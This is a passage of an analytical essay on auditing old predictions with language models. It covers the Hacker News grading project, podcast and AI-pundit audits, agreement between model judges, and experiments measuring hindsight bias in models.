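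Because one letter combines all these judgments, nobody can tell which of them went wrong. The C- for the Swift comment might mean that the model mistook a wish for a forecast, read "could" as "will", or thought that Swift's failure was easy to foresee. If the model had recorded each step separately, a critic could dispute the probability and accept the rest. Separate steps would also show where the outcome might have influenced the grade, though they wouldn't hide it from GPT-5.1, whose training data cover most of the decade. Showing that hindsight distorted the grades would take a second set from a judge who didn't know what happened, and the project has none.

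### What earned an A

Many of the grades had little to do with forecasting, as the reasons printed beside them show. These examples come from the top 40 and bottom 30 of the ranking.

| Remark in December 2015 | Grade | Kind of remark |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos will never again raise money at close to a $9 billion valuation | A+ | Forecast |
| Within 5–10 years, JavaScript skills will stop mattering | F | Forecast |
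| The experimental browser Servo now runs as several sandboxed processes | A+ | News |
| The US bomber commander Curtis LeMay had gun turrets removed from his planes | A | History |
| Operator overloading is a big help in graphics code | A | Technical opinion |
| Read the science writer Nick Lane | A | Taste that became more popular |
| Children of two or three cannot learn empathy | F | Factual error |

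The Servo comment is by pcwalton, who ranked first. As mistercheph noticed, it announces something the developers had already built. The model gave it an A+ for matching "how browser security evolved". The bomber comment helped the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (cstross) reach fourth place, though anyone could have checked it just as well in 2015. The false claim about children was also checkable at the time, and the model's own reason was that research contradicted it "both then and now".

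Opinions that later became popular are harder to classify. The commenter who admired Nick Lane got an A because Lane's "stature only grew", and tptacek, in second place, got an A for advice that fits how "mental-health discourse norms have evolved". LeroyRaz argued that grades like these reward the most conformist view, which is the one most likely to dominate the model's training data. That seems a little too harsh, because somebody who argued in 2015 for a practice that most programmers later adopted may well have had good judgment, especially if few people agreed at the time. But the grade doesn't distinguish between thinking a tool is good and expecting it to become popular.

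The model often graded comments that it described as not being predictions. The account in 24th place has 28 grades, mostly for moderating the site. In explaining at least twelve of them, the model wrote that the comment was not a prediction, or not really a predictive one. One such comment got an A for articulating the site's norms, and another got a B for fixing a link. The account in 14th place got a C for "no visible prediction" when its owner had only submitted an article. An account's rank therefore depends partly on these arbitrary grades.

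Karpathy accepted this criticism, replying in the thread that the model was "a little too willing to give out grades" for comments that were good or bad in a general sense. ComputerGuru suggested telling the model to ignore any comment that didn't speculate about something unsettled when it was posted, to leave out questions that remain open, and to return an empty list if nothing qualified. Those instructions would probably remove the history lessons and the link-fixing. They would also remove some premature credit, such as the A+ given partly for predicting that the AES cipher would stay safe for decades, when only one decade had passed. However, the model would still have access to the outcomes when applying the instructions.

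The model's input also included the usernames. Karpathy said that the model was impressively good at recognising who they belonged to, and that this seemed to bias its grades a little. The ranking includes a B+ for tptacek's December 2015 discussion of a business built around hacking contests. The model's reason for the grade includes being "candid later in life about why the business didn't work", which it could not have learned from the 2015 discussion. popinman322 proposed shuffling the names or replacing them with invented ones to measure the bias, but khafra doubted that this would work for well-known users, whom a model can recognise by their style.

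### Thirteen people with three grades each

Karpathy describes the ranking as an "imdb-style" average, after the film site, which pulls the scores of films with few votes towards the overall mean. The published scores fit this formula, where an A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4, a B as 3 and an F as 0:

score = (sum of grades + 3 × 3.07) ÷ (number of grades + 3)

In effect, everybody starts with three extra grades of about a B, which is presumably the average for all commenters. That is why the person in last place, who had three Fs and a D (an average of 0.25), appears with a D+ and a score of 1.46, which smugma took for a mistake.

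An adjustment like this is sensible, since otherwise one lucky remark could put someone at the top of the list. No account near the top or bottom has fewer than three grades, so the program probably leaves out people with one or two. But the adjustment is mild, given that it can take hundreds of forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Thirteen people whose three grades average an A are tied at 3.53, ranking 26th to 38th out of 1,505. One of them earned all three As within three days for promoting tools that set up secure web connections automatically, which is closer to one good prediction than to three.

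The formula also rewards people for posting a lot. The moderator's 28 grades average 3.59, which becomes 3.54 after the adjustment. The same average from three grades would have become 3.33. More grades justify more confidence in an average only if they measure forecasting, and many of the moderator's grades didn't.

### The case for a quick look

Karpathy wanted an excuse to try a new model, and he spent a few hours browsing the results, which he found very interesting. SourcePulse's *hn-time-capsule*, a summary of the project's code, quotes him as saying that 99% of it was "vibe coded" and that he doesn't intend to support it. It would be unfair to hold the project to the standard of a study. It seems to work well as a way into old discussions, and some of what it turned up is real foresight. hathawsh defended the grades with the example of a commenter who thought in 2015 that the smartwatch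 maker Pebble would not be more successful in the long run than Oculus, the virtual-reality company. Pebble shut down about a year later, and Oculus became the basis of Meta's virtual-reality business. Finding that comment again by hand would have cost more than the six cents it cost here.

Karpathy also published the prompt, the code and the data, and the ranking links each grade to its discussion. This let strangers find so many faults within days, though they didn't always agree on what was a fault. In 2015, slg wrote that Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, felt like an echo chamber. slg got a B- for having "implicitly" underestimated how long the site could last, but said the comment implied no such thing. npunt replied that on a forum about startups, many people would read such a complaint as saying the business wasn't viable. Both readings are reasonable, which is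 a good reason to choose one before finding out whether Product Hunt survived.

The grades could reasonably help somebody choose which old threads to read, but using them to rank people is harder to defend. The ranking presents the people at the top as prescient, and some readers immediately wanted to use it that way. One of them, modeless, wanted a browser extension to show a score beside every username on the site. The grades can't support that. Several commenters on the project described the ranking as a list of good comments, which is probably the fairest description of its upper half.

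### Extracting the predictions first

A similar project from late 2025 avoids the worst of these problems. dschnurr (2025) built a system to grade the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast about technology, business and politics. It extracts each prediction from the transcript, keeps the exact quotation and adds a cleaned-up summary. A model with web search then rates the prediction as right, wrong, ambiguous or too early to judge, and cites its sources. The hosts therefore get little credit for statements about the past, and forecasts that are still open don't have to count as correct. Readers can also compare the quotation with the summary to check whether the system changed the forecast.

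The audit's summaries sometimes add to the statements they grade. *E109* (2025), the audit's page on an episode from December 2022, quotes a host as saying, "I'm buying more Disney stock this year." The summary turns this into a prediction that the shares would rise enough to justify the purchase, and the verdict is "right" because they had gained about 20% by November 2025. In the same episode, a host said that some defence companies were "going to keep doing well for the next year at least". The summary adds "relative to the broader market", and the verdict is "wrong", partly because the S&P 500 returned 26.3% in 2023. Three of the four defence stocks fell that year, so that verdict would probably be the same without the comparison. But the Disney forecast might be judged wrong if it were compared with the index, since the shares gained less in nearly three years than the index did in the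 first.

The system also has no way to score a probability. In October 2021 a host was asked about Joe Biden and Donald Trump being on the ballot in 2024 and said, "I think it's 50–50 for both of them." *E52* (2025) marks this "wrong" on the grounds that both men were on the ballot. But no single outcome can show a 50% forecast to be wrong, and Biden was not on the ballot. He withdrew in July 2024 and the Democrats nominated Kamala Harris, as another verdict on the same page correctly records. Exactly one of the two events that the host had put at 50% happened. The mistaken verdict cites no source, unlike those around it.

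Without rules fixed in advance, the model also graded hedged and conditional forecasts inconsistently. In the December 2022 episode, one host said of Trump's chances in the Republican primaries, "I think he might win," and the model graded this "right". Another said that Trump "might not run again" if his rival Ron DeSantis kept polling well. The model graded this "wrong", even though DeSantis's polling weakened, according to the verdict itself. In the 2021 episode, a host made a very similar forecast, that Trump would not run if his media company went public at about $20 billion. The company was worth far less when it went public, and the model graded the forecast "ambiguous" because the condition had not been met.

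A forecast with no deadline also can't be proved wrong. In 2021, a host predicted a fall in technology valuations "like the year 2000", adding, "Who knows when it is". The Nasdaq index then fell by about 33%, compared with about 78% after 2000. The model still graded the forecast "right", because some funds that held the most speculative shares fell by around 80%. It selected those funds as the test after it had data on their losses.

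To check for bias, dschnurr ran the evaluations through a second model, whose right-or-wrong grades matched the first model's 89% of the time. This comparison can catch biases specific to one model, but it can't rule out shared hindsight bias, because both models had information about the outcomes.

The audit found that most hosts did little better than a coin flip. That comparison is fair only if the events they predicted had an even chance of happening. Someone who is right half the time about events that each had a 10% chance is an extraordinary forecaster, but would score no better than a coin flip in this audit.

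## Checking a model's verdicts against a person and a second model

In the audit of the *All-In* podcast, a second model agreed with 89% of the first model's verdicts. Both models may have been right nearly every time or made many of the same mistakes. Comparing a model's verdicts with a person's grades has a similar weakness, because the person usually knows how things turned out too. Two audits of writing about AI, one from early 2025 and one from March 2026, relied on these checks.

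### One person's grades for "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how each year from 2022 to 2026 might go. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) picked out every statement about 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction. He then spent about an hour grading them.

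He took his rubric from Arb Research, which in 2022 scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Each prediction gets 2 for correctness if it was clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong. It also gets a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. A 1 means people generally knew it already, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but followed the trend, 4 that it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to base it on. Arb called the product of correctness and difficulty "smartness".

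| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column adds up the yearly figures. The post's totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong predictions are each one too low, and it gives an average correctness of 1.43, while the table gives 1.34. These differences may be because Spicer changed some grades after showing them to another forecaster, Eli Lifland. On any of these figures, more than half the predictions were fully right. Spicer found this remarkable because Kokotajlo had offered the story as one way things might go, not as a list of forecasts.

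How remarkable the forecasting record is depends on the difficulty ratings. Its average smartness was 3.37, compared with 2.50 for Asimov, though Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Arb's difficulty levels describe what people knew when the forecaster was writing, so a rater could use documents from 2021 to settle many of the ratings. But Spicer rated mostly by intuition in 2025, already knowing what had happened.

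Every prediction that he graded as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Fair grading would produce something like this, because hard predictions fail more often. Hindsight bias would produce the same pattern, because knowing the outcome makes failed predictions seem far-fetched and successful ones seem like common sense. The ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Hindsight affects the smartness score only through the successes, since the score multiplies the difficulty of each failure by zero. If knowing the outcomes led Spicer to rate every difficulty one point too low, Kokotajlo's average should have been about 1.3 points higher, which is more than his lead over Asimov. Arb's graders also knew the outcomes, so comparing the two men may be fairer than relying on either score alone.

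The grades contain ordinary mistakes as well. One of the predictions that most impressed Spicer was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He first cited as evidence a model that had used about a fourteenth of that. A commenter pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer corrected the reference.

### What o3-mini did with the same text

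Spicer then tried to automate the work with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. The model is now old, and he ran it without web search, so its results are mainly useful as a record of how such audits began.

The model read the text twice, looking for more predictions the second time, and listed 29. Spicer judged 23 of them valid, and he says he found 33 himself. Two of the 23 were predictions he had overlooked, one in an aside containing the words "I predict". So even a weak model was useful as a second reader for finding forecasts.

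The model also changed some of the forecasts. It merged separate claims about the size, cost and training time of the largest models into one prediction. It assigned the date 2030 to a passage from the 2024 section about Chinese leaders bringing forward their plans for Taiwan. Spicer gives three examples of predictions the model missed, all about something not happening or not working well, such as AIs not deceiving people in clever ways. Three examples don't prove a pattern, but an auditor should check for such omissions, because forecasts of this kind are easy to overlook and can still be wrong. Another of the three was that letting models write notes to themselves would disappoint in 2024. Reasoning models, including o3-mini, work in much this way, so leaving that prediction out probably improved Kokotajlo's record.

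Because o3-mini's training data ended in October 2023, Spicer had it grade only the predictions for 2022 and 2023. On average, its correctness scores differed from his by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its difficulty ratings differed by 0.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the comparison covered the 19 predictions in the table for those years, o3-mini matched his correctness scores less closely than giving every prediction a 2 would have, which would have produced an average difference of 0.47. Giving every prediction a 1 would have produced a difference of 0.74, about the same as o3-mini's.

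Even so, he found the model's reasons generally compelling, and thought that most of the disagreements came from facts it could have found with a search. The exception was a prediction about 2030, perhaps the one it had misdated, for which the model produced a plausible account of the outcome. Checking the date would have prevented this. But if a model can produce a convincing argument for a verdict on something that hasn't happened yet, its convincing arguments are weak evidence that its other verdicts are right.

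A smaller trial seems more encouraging. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave models a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. Ten of the predictions they found matched ones on Arb's list, and seven of those got the same correctness score. However, he had adjusted the prompt several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement partly reflects those adjustments. With only ten predictions, the true rate of agreement could also be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. GPT-4o found 6 predictions in the article on one run and 17 on another, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, while the reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17.

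For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the blogger Dan Luu used a newer ChatGPT to list predictions by Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic, and then read the posts it linked. Luu thought ChatGPT had misread some of them, generally in a way that turned the post into a failed prediction. Hindsight would normally have the opposite effect, shifting the reading of a vague note towards what happened. Zitron's fame as a sceptic may have biased the model towards reading his posts as predictions of failure, but this is a guess, since Luu gives no count of the misreadings. An audit that used the list unchecked would have made Zitron's record look worse than it was.

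### How far apart people are

A gap of 0.75 is hard to judge without knowing how far two people would differ on the same predictions. Lifland did not go through all of Spicer's grades carefully, so we can't learn this from the 2025 evaluation. In other audits, people have differed a great deal.

In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, Luu disputed several predictions that Arb had marked as clearly right. Luu would not have counted two of them as predictions at all, because one was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport and the other said only that something "may well" happen. The disagreement is larger for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose supporters credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one of them had cited for this figure and found 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. Much of the difference comes from how literally the grader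 reads. For example, Kurzweil wrote that neural nets *and* genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because of the "and".

Because strict and generous readers differ this much, a model can agree well with one competent person and badly with another. An auditor can reduce the difference by deciding beforehand how to treat near misses, two-part predictions and words like "may". Two people could then grade the same list separately to measure the remaining disagreement.

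*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes this comparison for other kinds of judgment. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When choosing the better of two answers on a wide range of subjects, people reached 0.92 and the best model 0.75, so the model had room to improve. When grading answers to technical questions, people reached only 0.56 and the best model 0.62. Training a model to agree more closely with one of those human graders might only teach it that person's quirks.

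### The 2,218 claims of Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the best-known critics of large language models. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, and to score them on the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that the evidence could settle. He did best when pointing to specific technical faults. The evidence supported 57% of his 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and contradicted 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble.

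Claude scored the individual claims using its own judgment, while ChatGPT worked through 164 themes, relying on documents published by AI companies. In a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage, davegoldblatt described the ChatGPT pipeline as a conservative cross-check and said the two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and the bubble, but disagreed on "edge cases". A critic, dvt, doubted that companies' blogs would ever confirm a claim that the companies were doing badly. If dvt is right, ChatGPT's support for such a claim is fairly strong evidence, but a lack of support means little.

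Matching percentages for a group of claims can also hide disagreement about individual claims. Suppose two models each judge 68 of the 120 claims about hallucination (57%) to be supported. They could agree on as few as 16 claims and disagree about the other 104. Real models would surely agree more often than that, but the percentages don't show how often.

No person checked the verdicts. When dvt asked why the dataset marked a claim about Tesla's marketing as supported, davegoldblatt conceded that it held no evidence for individual verdicts and that the answer was just "Claude said so". Evidence for the Tesla claim did exist, such as official investigations of crashes, but the dataset didn't record any. davegoldblatt also had no good answer to the worry that a language model was judging claims about language models. He told dvt that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict,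 and was useful for seeing how Marcus's themes changed over time.

Other readers objected to the headline. One, cortesi, listed claims marked as supported that were obvious or mere opinion, including the remark that a cat in a picture shouldn't have a human hand. As with the Hacker News grades, remarks like this raise a score without showing foresight. Another reader, ripped_britches, thought an overall percentage was the wrong measure for someone whose main claim was that deep learning had hit a wall. davegoldblatt agreed that overall accuracy was "a distraction", even though it was the finding in the title. A third reader suggested linking the claims together, so that a true claim would earn less credit if Marcus had used it to support a false one. This would be harder to automate but would come closer to judging his argument.

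davegoldblatt invited critics to check the verdicts and report mistakes. latexr refused, saying that this was work the author should have done first. Publishing the data did make the faults easy to find, as it had for Karpathy's project, but an invitation to check is no substitute for having checked. The mistakes that strangers report are also the ones that happened to catch their attention, so they don't give an error rate.

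### Stating the opposite

Marcus has also graded himself, announcing that all seven of his short predictions for 2024 had come true. He asked a critic on the forum LessWrong for a critique. The critic wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted 2024 better. One prediction was that there would be 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4. The critic counted over 20, which fits the opposite, fewer than 7 or more than 10. Marcus got full credit for predicting that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations, because the opposite was clearly false. The critic gave him 3.25 out of 7 in total, but conceded that somebody could argue for 4 or, at a stretch, 5.

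When converted to Arb's scale from 0 to 2, Marcus's grades and the critic's differed by an average of 1.07 per prediction. That is more than the 0.75 between o3-mini's grades and Spicer's, partly because Marcus was grading his own predictions.

Stating the opposite of a prediction is a good way to find out if it rules almost nothing out. Zitron once wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The opposite is that it would survive without raising much, which hardly anyone expected, since OpenAI's own projections had its costs exceeding its revenue. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu gave Zitron no credit because the prediction was nearly a tautology. In a list on Reddit, someone had quoted only the part about collapse and counted it as a failure.

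The test is fair only if the opposite is chosen fairly, though. Marcus had predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption" of AI. The critic took the opposite to be adoption either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. Many outcomes fall between modest and historic, and the test doesn't cover them. Marcus also predicted that 2024 would bring no massive advance, adding "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5" in brackets. No model called GPT-5 appeared that year, but the first reasoning models did, and the critic thought these were a massive advance. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick and deserved credit for it. A commenter answered that his score would then depend on what OpenAI chose to call its products.

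The critic already knew what had happened in 2024 before writing the opposites, so hindsight could have influenced the wording. An auditor can avoid this by having someone write each opposite from the prediction alone. A model could then choose between the two versions, but the auditor should show it each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the weakest model they tested and 14.7% from a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7. If a verdict changes with the order, the auditor should treat it as undecided.

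### How much agreement between two models is worth

Suppose two models grade claims as right or wrong, and each is correct 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same claim only 4% of the time, so a verdict they share is very likely to be correct. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often, but a shared verdict will be less likely to be correct.

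| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Different verdicts | 32% | 10% |
| Chance that a shared verdict is correct | 94% | 83% |

With the correlated mistakes, the models agree 90% of the time, but their shared verdicts are only three percentage points more reliable than one model's alone. The 89% agreement in the *All-In* audit is therefore hard to interpret. It could come from two independent models that were each correct 94% of the time, or from two models that were each correct 80% of the time and whose mistakes had a correlation of 0.66.

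Yang and colleagues measured such correlations by asking the same model for several verdicts on the same question, with some randomness in its answers. Each verdict chose the better of two responses to an instruction, on a benchmark designed to be tricky. Correlations between the mistakes ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, so taking a majority vote barely helped. The smallest Qwen3 model was correct 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was correct less than half the time, independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. For a model that is correct 80% of the time, three independent votes would raise accuracy to 90%, but votes with a correlation of 0.7 would raise it only to about 80.5%.

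These correlations are for one model answering repeatedly, and two models from different companies should be less correlated. Yang and colleagues also tested panels of different models, which did worse than they would have if their mistakes were independent, but they didn't report a correlation for these panels. Nobody has measured the correlation between Claude and ChatGPT on Marcus's claims, so we don't know how strongly their agreement supports a verdict.

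In a small example with current models, Luu asked ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 to check the facts in a post on Zitron before publishing it. A year earlier Luu had found such checks nearly useless, but these were "halfway decent" and led to several corrections. ChatGPT found every error that Claude found, and more, so the second model added nothing in this case. A reader later pointed out that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, which Luu and both models had apparently missed.

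Models can also agree because they have read the same page. Lenz compared verdicts from five leading systems, using recent claims to keep ready-made answers out of the models' training data and searches. This is hard to do for a public figure's old forecasts, because other people have usually published verdicts on them. A model that looks up whether Marcus was right may find the argument on LessWrong and repeat one side of it.

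Both models and the person checking them are also likely to share hindsight bias, because they usually know the outcomes. Comparing their verdicts can reveal misread sentences, invented dates and missing facts, but all three could agree perfectly on how hard an outcome was to predict and still be wrong in the same direction.

Having the models debate does not make their mistakes independent either. When Yang and colleagues let pairs of models argue for up to three rounds, the accuracy of the weakest model's final verdicts rose by about 0.3 if its partner was much stronger. Between similar models, the gain was 0.05 at most. But their program did not save the raw answers, and it counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for option A, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the arguments. The Marcus project also combined the results of its two pipelines. An auditor who combines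 verdicts should first save each model's original verdict and evidence, so that a critic can see what changed.

Somebody with limited time to check an audit will probably start with the verdicts on which the models disagree. Those verdicts include none of the mistakes the models share. In the example above, a person who checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts on which the models agreed would find about 6 mistakes if the models' errors were independent and about 17 if the correlation was 0.7. For the Marcus dataset, 100 checks would cover less than 5% of the claims.

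## Experiments that show a model the outcome

Every grader in the public audits knew the outcomes, so nobody can tell how much that knowledge changed the grades. An experiment can measure this effect by asking a model the same question in separate sessions, revealing the outcome in only some of them, and comparing the answers. The same model can serve as its own control because it has no memory of earlier sessions when it starts a new one.

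### Four ways of asking how likely something was

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran this comparison on five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The study covers several biases, and Experiment B covers hindsight. It uses 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, from COPA, a public set of questions about cause and effect. In an invented example, a woman leaves her bicycle unlocked outside a shop, and either somebody steals it or she rides it home.

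Jhang asked for the probability of each outcome in four ways:

- The model read only the situation and gave a probability.
- The model learned that the outcome had happened. The prompt told it to set this aside and reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone".
- The model learned the outcome and got the same request for a reconstructed prediction, but no instruction to set the outcome aside.
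- The model learned the outcome and then got the plain question about how likely it was, worded as if nothing had been revealed.

Every answer came from a new session without tools or web search. In separate sessions, Jhang presented each of an item's two possible outcomes as the one that had happened. A model therefore couldn't raise its estimates for both outcomes just by recognising the true one.

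Let F₁ and F₂ be the probabilities that a model gives the two outcomes when it knows neither, and let H₁ and H₂ be the ones it gives after learning that outcome 1 or outcome 2 happened. The shift for the item is

½ [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

If a model's estimate rises from 30% to 40% when the prompt reports the theft, and from 70% to 76% when it reports the ride home, the average shift is 8 percentage points. Human-like hindsight bias makes the shift positive.

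| Model | Shift with the instruction to set the outcome aside | Shift without the instruction | Average answer to the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

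The shifts are in percentage points. Jhang reports the difference between the two wordings. Adding that difference to the shift with the instruction gives the shift without the instruction.

Knowing the outcome did not raise the estimates when the prompt said to set it aside, although Jhang had predicted that it would. Five of the six average shifts are below zero, and no 95% interval extends above 3 points. Fischhoff's students were given a similar instruction, but their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points.

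It isn't clear why the estimates fell. The models may have overcorrected. Jhang mentions the wording of the request, noise in the estimates made without the outcome, and the chance that the models had seen COPA in training, but doesn't settle on a cause. The average could also hide opposite errors. If a model lowered its estimates for likely outcomes and raised them for unlikely ones, the changes would cancel, and an auditor would misjudge the difficulty of both.

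### Hindsight or a different question

Without the instruction, three of the models raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points when shown the outcome, more than four times the average shift among Fischhoff's students. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, their estimates without the outcome must have averaged 54% at most. If that average was about 45%, their estimates with the outcome averaged more than 90%.

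GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have answered a different question from the one it was asked. The prompt said that the event had happened, so the model may have reported how sure it was of that. Adding one instruction removed the whole shift, which would be surprising if the outcome had distorted the model's view of the situation. The shift doesn't look much like the bias that Fischhoff found, which hardly shrank when he asked students to ignore the outcome.

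Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort seem to have done the opposite, often treating even the plain question as a request for a forecast. When the prompt reported an event and then asked the plain question, they gave that event an average probability of only about 75%. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort lowered its shift without the instruction from 9.0 to −3.1, but also lowered its answer to the plain question from 94% to 76%.

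An auditor has to ask separately whether an event happened and how likely it would have looked beforehand. "How likely was it that the bridge would reopen?" could mean either, so two good models could answer it very differently.

In the five-note example, the true skill score was 0.144, slightly better than the market. That score would change if a model supplied the baselines, its estimates for the three events that happened shifted as GPT-6.1 Sol's did, and the other two baselines stayed the same. With the instruction, the three baselines would fall by 2.3 points and the measured skill would rise to 0.18. Without that one sentence in the prompt, they would rise by 46 points, capped at 100%, and the measured skill would fall to −0.48, making the notes look far worse than the market.

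Someone who reads only Jhang's main results could miss this. Those results include the effect of removing the instruction only for Sonnet (3.9 points) and for Gemini at high effort (0.85), because only those two comparisons were planned. The effects of about 50 points are in the appendix tables. They are descriptive, but their intervals are far from zero.

A single pair of answers also doesn't reliably show how hindsight affects a particular note. When Jhang repeated some of the prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number in 70 of 96 cases, Sonnet in 45 and gpt-oss-120b in 36. Averaging over 90 items reduces this noise, but a notebook may have only one entry about the bridge.

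All these figures come from tests in which models gave a single number. Jhang separately tested a format in which the model gives five weighted estimates and a program averages them. When told to set the outcome aside, gpt-oss-120b had a shift of zero in the single-number format but +6.2 points in the five-estimate format. An auditor should therefore test a model for hindsight bias in the same answer format that the audit uses.

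### Longer records and later rewriting

Jhang's situations are short, and everything the model needs for its estimate is in the prompt. Setting the outcome aside may be easy when the model only has to ignore one sentence and reread the others. A forecasting record is longer, and its meaning depends on what else people knew at the time.

Patients' histories are a closer match. In *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning*, Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias when the models saw complete clinical timelines. An earlier study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. On average, those models preferred change, whereas people tend to prefer the status quo, which is a reason not to assume that models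 copy human biases.

Hindsight can also be in the text before the model reads it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied tests of AI diagnosis. Researchers usually build these tests from old hospital records, so the case description often comes from notes that somebody wrote after learning the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues prepared several descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency cases. One used mainly the record from the patient's arrival and the earlier medical history. Another was a summary that a language model had written from the later notes, like the summaries these tests use. A third was the history from the discharge report.

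Four models chose the right diagnosis group out of 50 in 25.4% of cases with the description from arrival, 39.7% with the summary and 45.3% with the discharge history. Zhu and colleagues then deleted the names of diagnoses from every version, which lowered all the scores by a few points but left the gaps the same. The remaining clues included the choice of symptoms, such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the gut. A doctor may have heard about that symptom when the patient arrived or picked it out later because it fitted the diagnosis. The hospital data contain no notes of what patients told the emergency doctor, so the researchers treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

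The same could happen to a notebook. Suppose the January entry about the bridge mentioned a promising inspection, a strike and a budget dispute. In July, after the bridge has reopened, the owner or the owner's assistant shortens the entry so that it mentions only the inspection. The summary is accurate and doesn't mention the reopening, but anybody who reads it will think the bridge was more likely to reopen than it looked in January. An auditor should therefore work from the original entries, not from summaries, even those the assistant made to save space.

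In the hospital tests, the extra information raised the scores of six diagnostic systems but barely changed their ranking. This is mildly encouraging for comparing sources, if the owner's summaries treat every source alike. They may not, because people are more likely to rewrite the entries they care about.

### A sound choice with an unlucky result

Models may also let a result influence how they judge the person who made the decision. *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. The models tested, which are now several generations old, showed much larger effects than people had.

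In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 recent models on a related problem. AI systems that repeat similar tasks often write lessons from earlier attempts and read them before the next one. If an attempt failed because of bad luck, the lesson may be to abandon a good method.

Nakayashiki made up 256 recurring tasks, such as exporting a company's sales records. Each task came with two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary failure.

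A single failure should hardly change anyone's view of the better tool. In one sample task, that tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%), while the other had worked in only 60%. Another failure would lower the better tool's rate to 83.8%.

The model read the previous run and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published system. Then a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run after seeing the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. The note was either the lesson, a lesson the model had written after the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task. This design holds the evidence constant, because the lesson contains no observations about the tools beyond those in the log and the previous result.

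After the better tool failed through bad luck, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% both with an irrelevant note and with a lesson from a successful run, so simply having a lesson wasn't the cause.

Some of these switches may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks and about 18 points in the others. Switching is harder to justify in the tasks with the note, but without it, a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken, so trying the other one isn't clearly a mistake.

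The lesson also had to accompany a report of failure to have this effect. When the same lesson accompanied a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect might come from mentioning the failure twice.

### Eleven models and two changes to the instructions

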